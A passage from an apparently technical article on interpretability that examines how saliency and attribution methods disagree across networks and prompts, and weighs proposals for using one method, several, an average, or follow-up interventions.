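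Earlier work had also shown that a model can predict the tumour type in this dataset from parts of the image outside the tumour. A faithful map may therefore highlight areas outside the tumour, just as a faithful map for a train classifier may highlight the tracks. The experiment used one saliency method and one random seed, and did not measure the consistency that the training was meant to improve.

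### One method, several, an average or an intervention?

Researchers disagree about what to do when findings depend on the saliency method. Some think a single well-chosen method is enough. Elangovan and Ting object that there are no agreed criteria for matching a method to a network, and that medical imaging researchers use Grad-CAM mostly out of habit.

Choosing the winner of a published benchmark doesn't solve this problem. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compared how saliency methods ranked on different image architectures and found only a weak correlation, with a confidence interval of 0.21 to 0.48. The correlation was 0.17 between a conventional convolutional network and one with a simplified form of attention. The wording of a prompt can also change which method wins. In one test by Basu and Chakraborty on GPT-2, attention beat the gradient by 10.7 points with a standard prompt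 and lost by 11.8 points with a shorter one.

*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) also found that rankings of methods differed between networks, datasets and tests, but were very consistent across checkpoints from the same training run. Someone studying a single model as it trains could therefore test several methods on one checkpoint and use the best one on the others. A single method is also enough when the claim is limited to what that method measures, as Elangovan and Ting accept.

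For broader claims, Elangovan and Ting want conferences and journals to require at least two methods "with different mathematical foundations". This would discourage researchers from reporting only the more flattering result, such as InceptionV3's 0.777 without its 0.643. As worded, however, pairing integrated gradients with input times gradient might satisfy the requirement, because their formulas differ even though both multiply by the input. The second method needs to differ in the part of the computation that is in doubt. If that part is the input factor, for example, the vanilla gradient is a better second method.

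They also propose that benchmarks penalise networks whose stability scores vary between methods. With two methods, the variance is a quarter of the squared difference between the scores, or 0.00002 for DenseNet201 and about 0.0045 for each of the other two networks. But a network that scored 0.2 with both methods would have zero variance, so it would avoid the penalty. Adding several near-copies of one method can also lower the variance without making any network more reliable.

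Elangovan and Ting recommend choosing the network with the most consistent explanations when predictive performance is equal, and they name DenseNet201. All three networks have an AUC above 0.99, but DenseNet201 was 93.6% accurate and the other two 97.3%, so it made more than twice as many errors. That is a large loss of accuracy in exchange for a smaller difference between two heatmap methods. They also propose that medical device makers state their saliency method when they apply for approval and validate any later change. This is easier to defend because it prevents makers from switching methods after the results are known.

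A third option is to average several methods. Elangovan and Ting mention AGREE, which weights each method by its confidence, but they doubt that a composite score could settle which of two conflicting conclusions should guide a decision. Averaging does reduce error if the methods estimate the same quantity and make different mistakes. If m methods have errors with variance σ² and correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

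$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\right).$$

Averaging three methods cuts the variance to a third if their errors are independent, but removes only about 7% of it if the errors correlate at 0.9. For averaging to help, the methods also have to measure the same thing. Rahman and colleagues rank features by averaging integrated gradients, input times gradient and the vanilla gradient, after rescaling each to run from 0 to 1. A feature that scores 0.9 on the first two and 0.1 on the vanilla gradient gets 0.63, while one that scores 0.1 on the first two and 0.9 on the vanilla gradient gets 0.37. The average favors the feature that the two related methods score highly and hides their disagreement with the third.

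Finally, researchers can use saliency scores to make a shortlist and then intervene on each candidate. This tests the claim itself, but the result still depends on the intervention, as with the 4.0% and 83.0% for GPT-2. Basu and Chakraborty found that changing how they removed tokens moved 5 of 28 results for attention across their threshold for positive evidence. They recommend using at least two removal methods and treating any gap between their results as uncertainty about the explanation.

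As with attribution patching, the shortlist can also miss features that the saliency method underrates. For their larger models, Delisle and Tan pooled the top 256 features from zero ablation, activation times gradient and integrated gradients. They added the features most closely aligned with the dominant direction and 256 others chosen at random. In Qwen-2.5-7B this left 644 of 5,098 active features to test. The random features are a useful safeguard because large effects in several of them would suggest that the rankings had missed many other important features.
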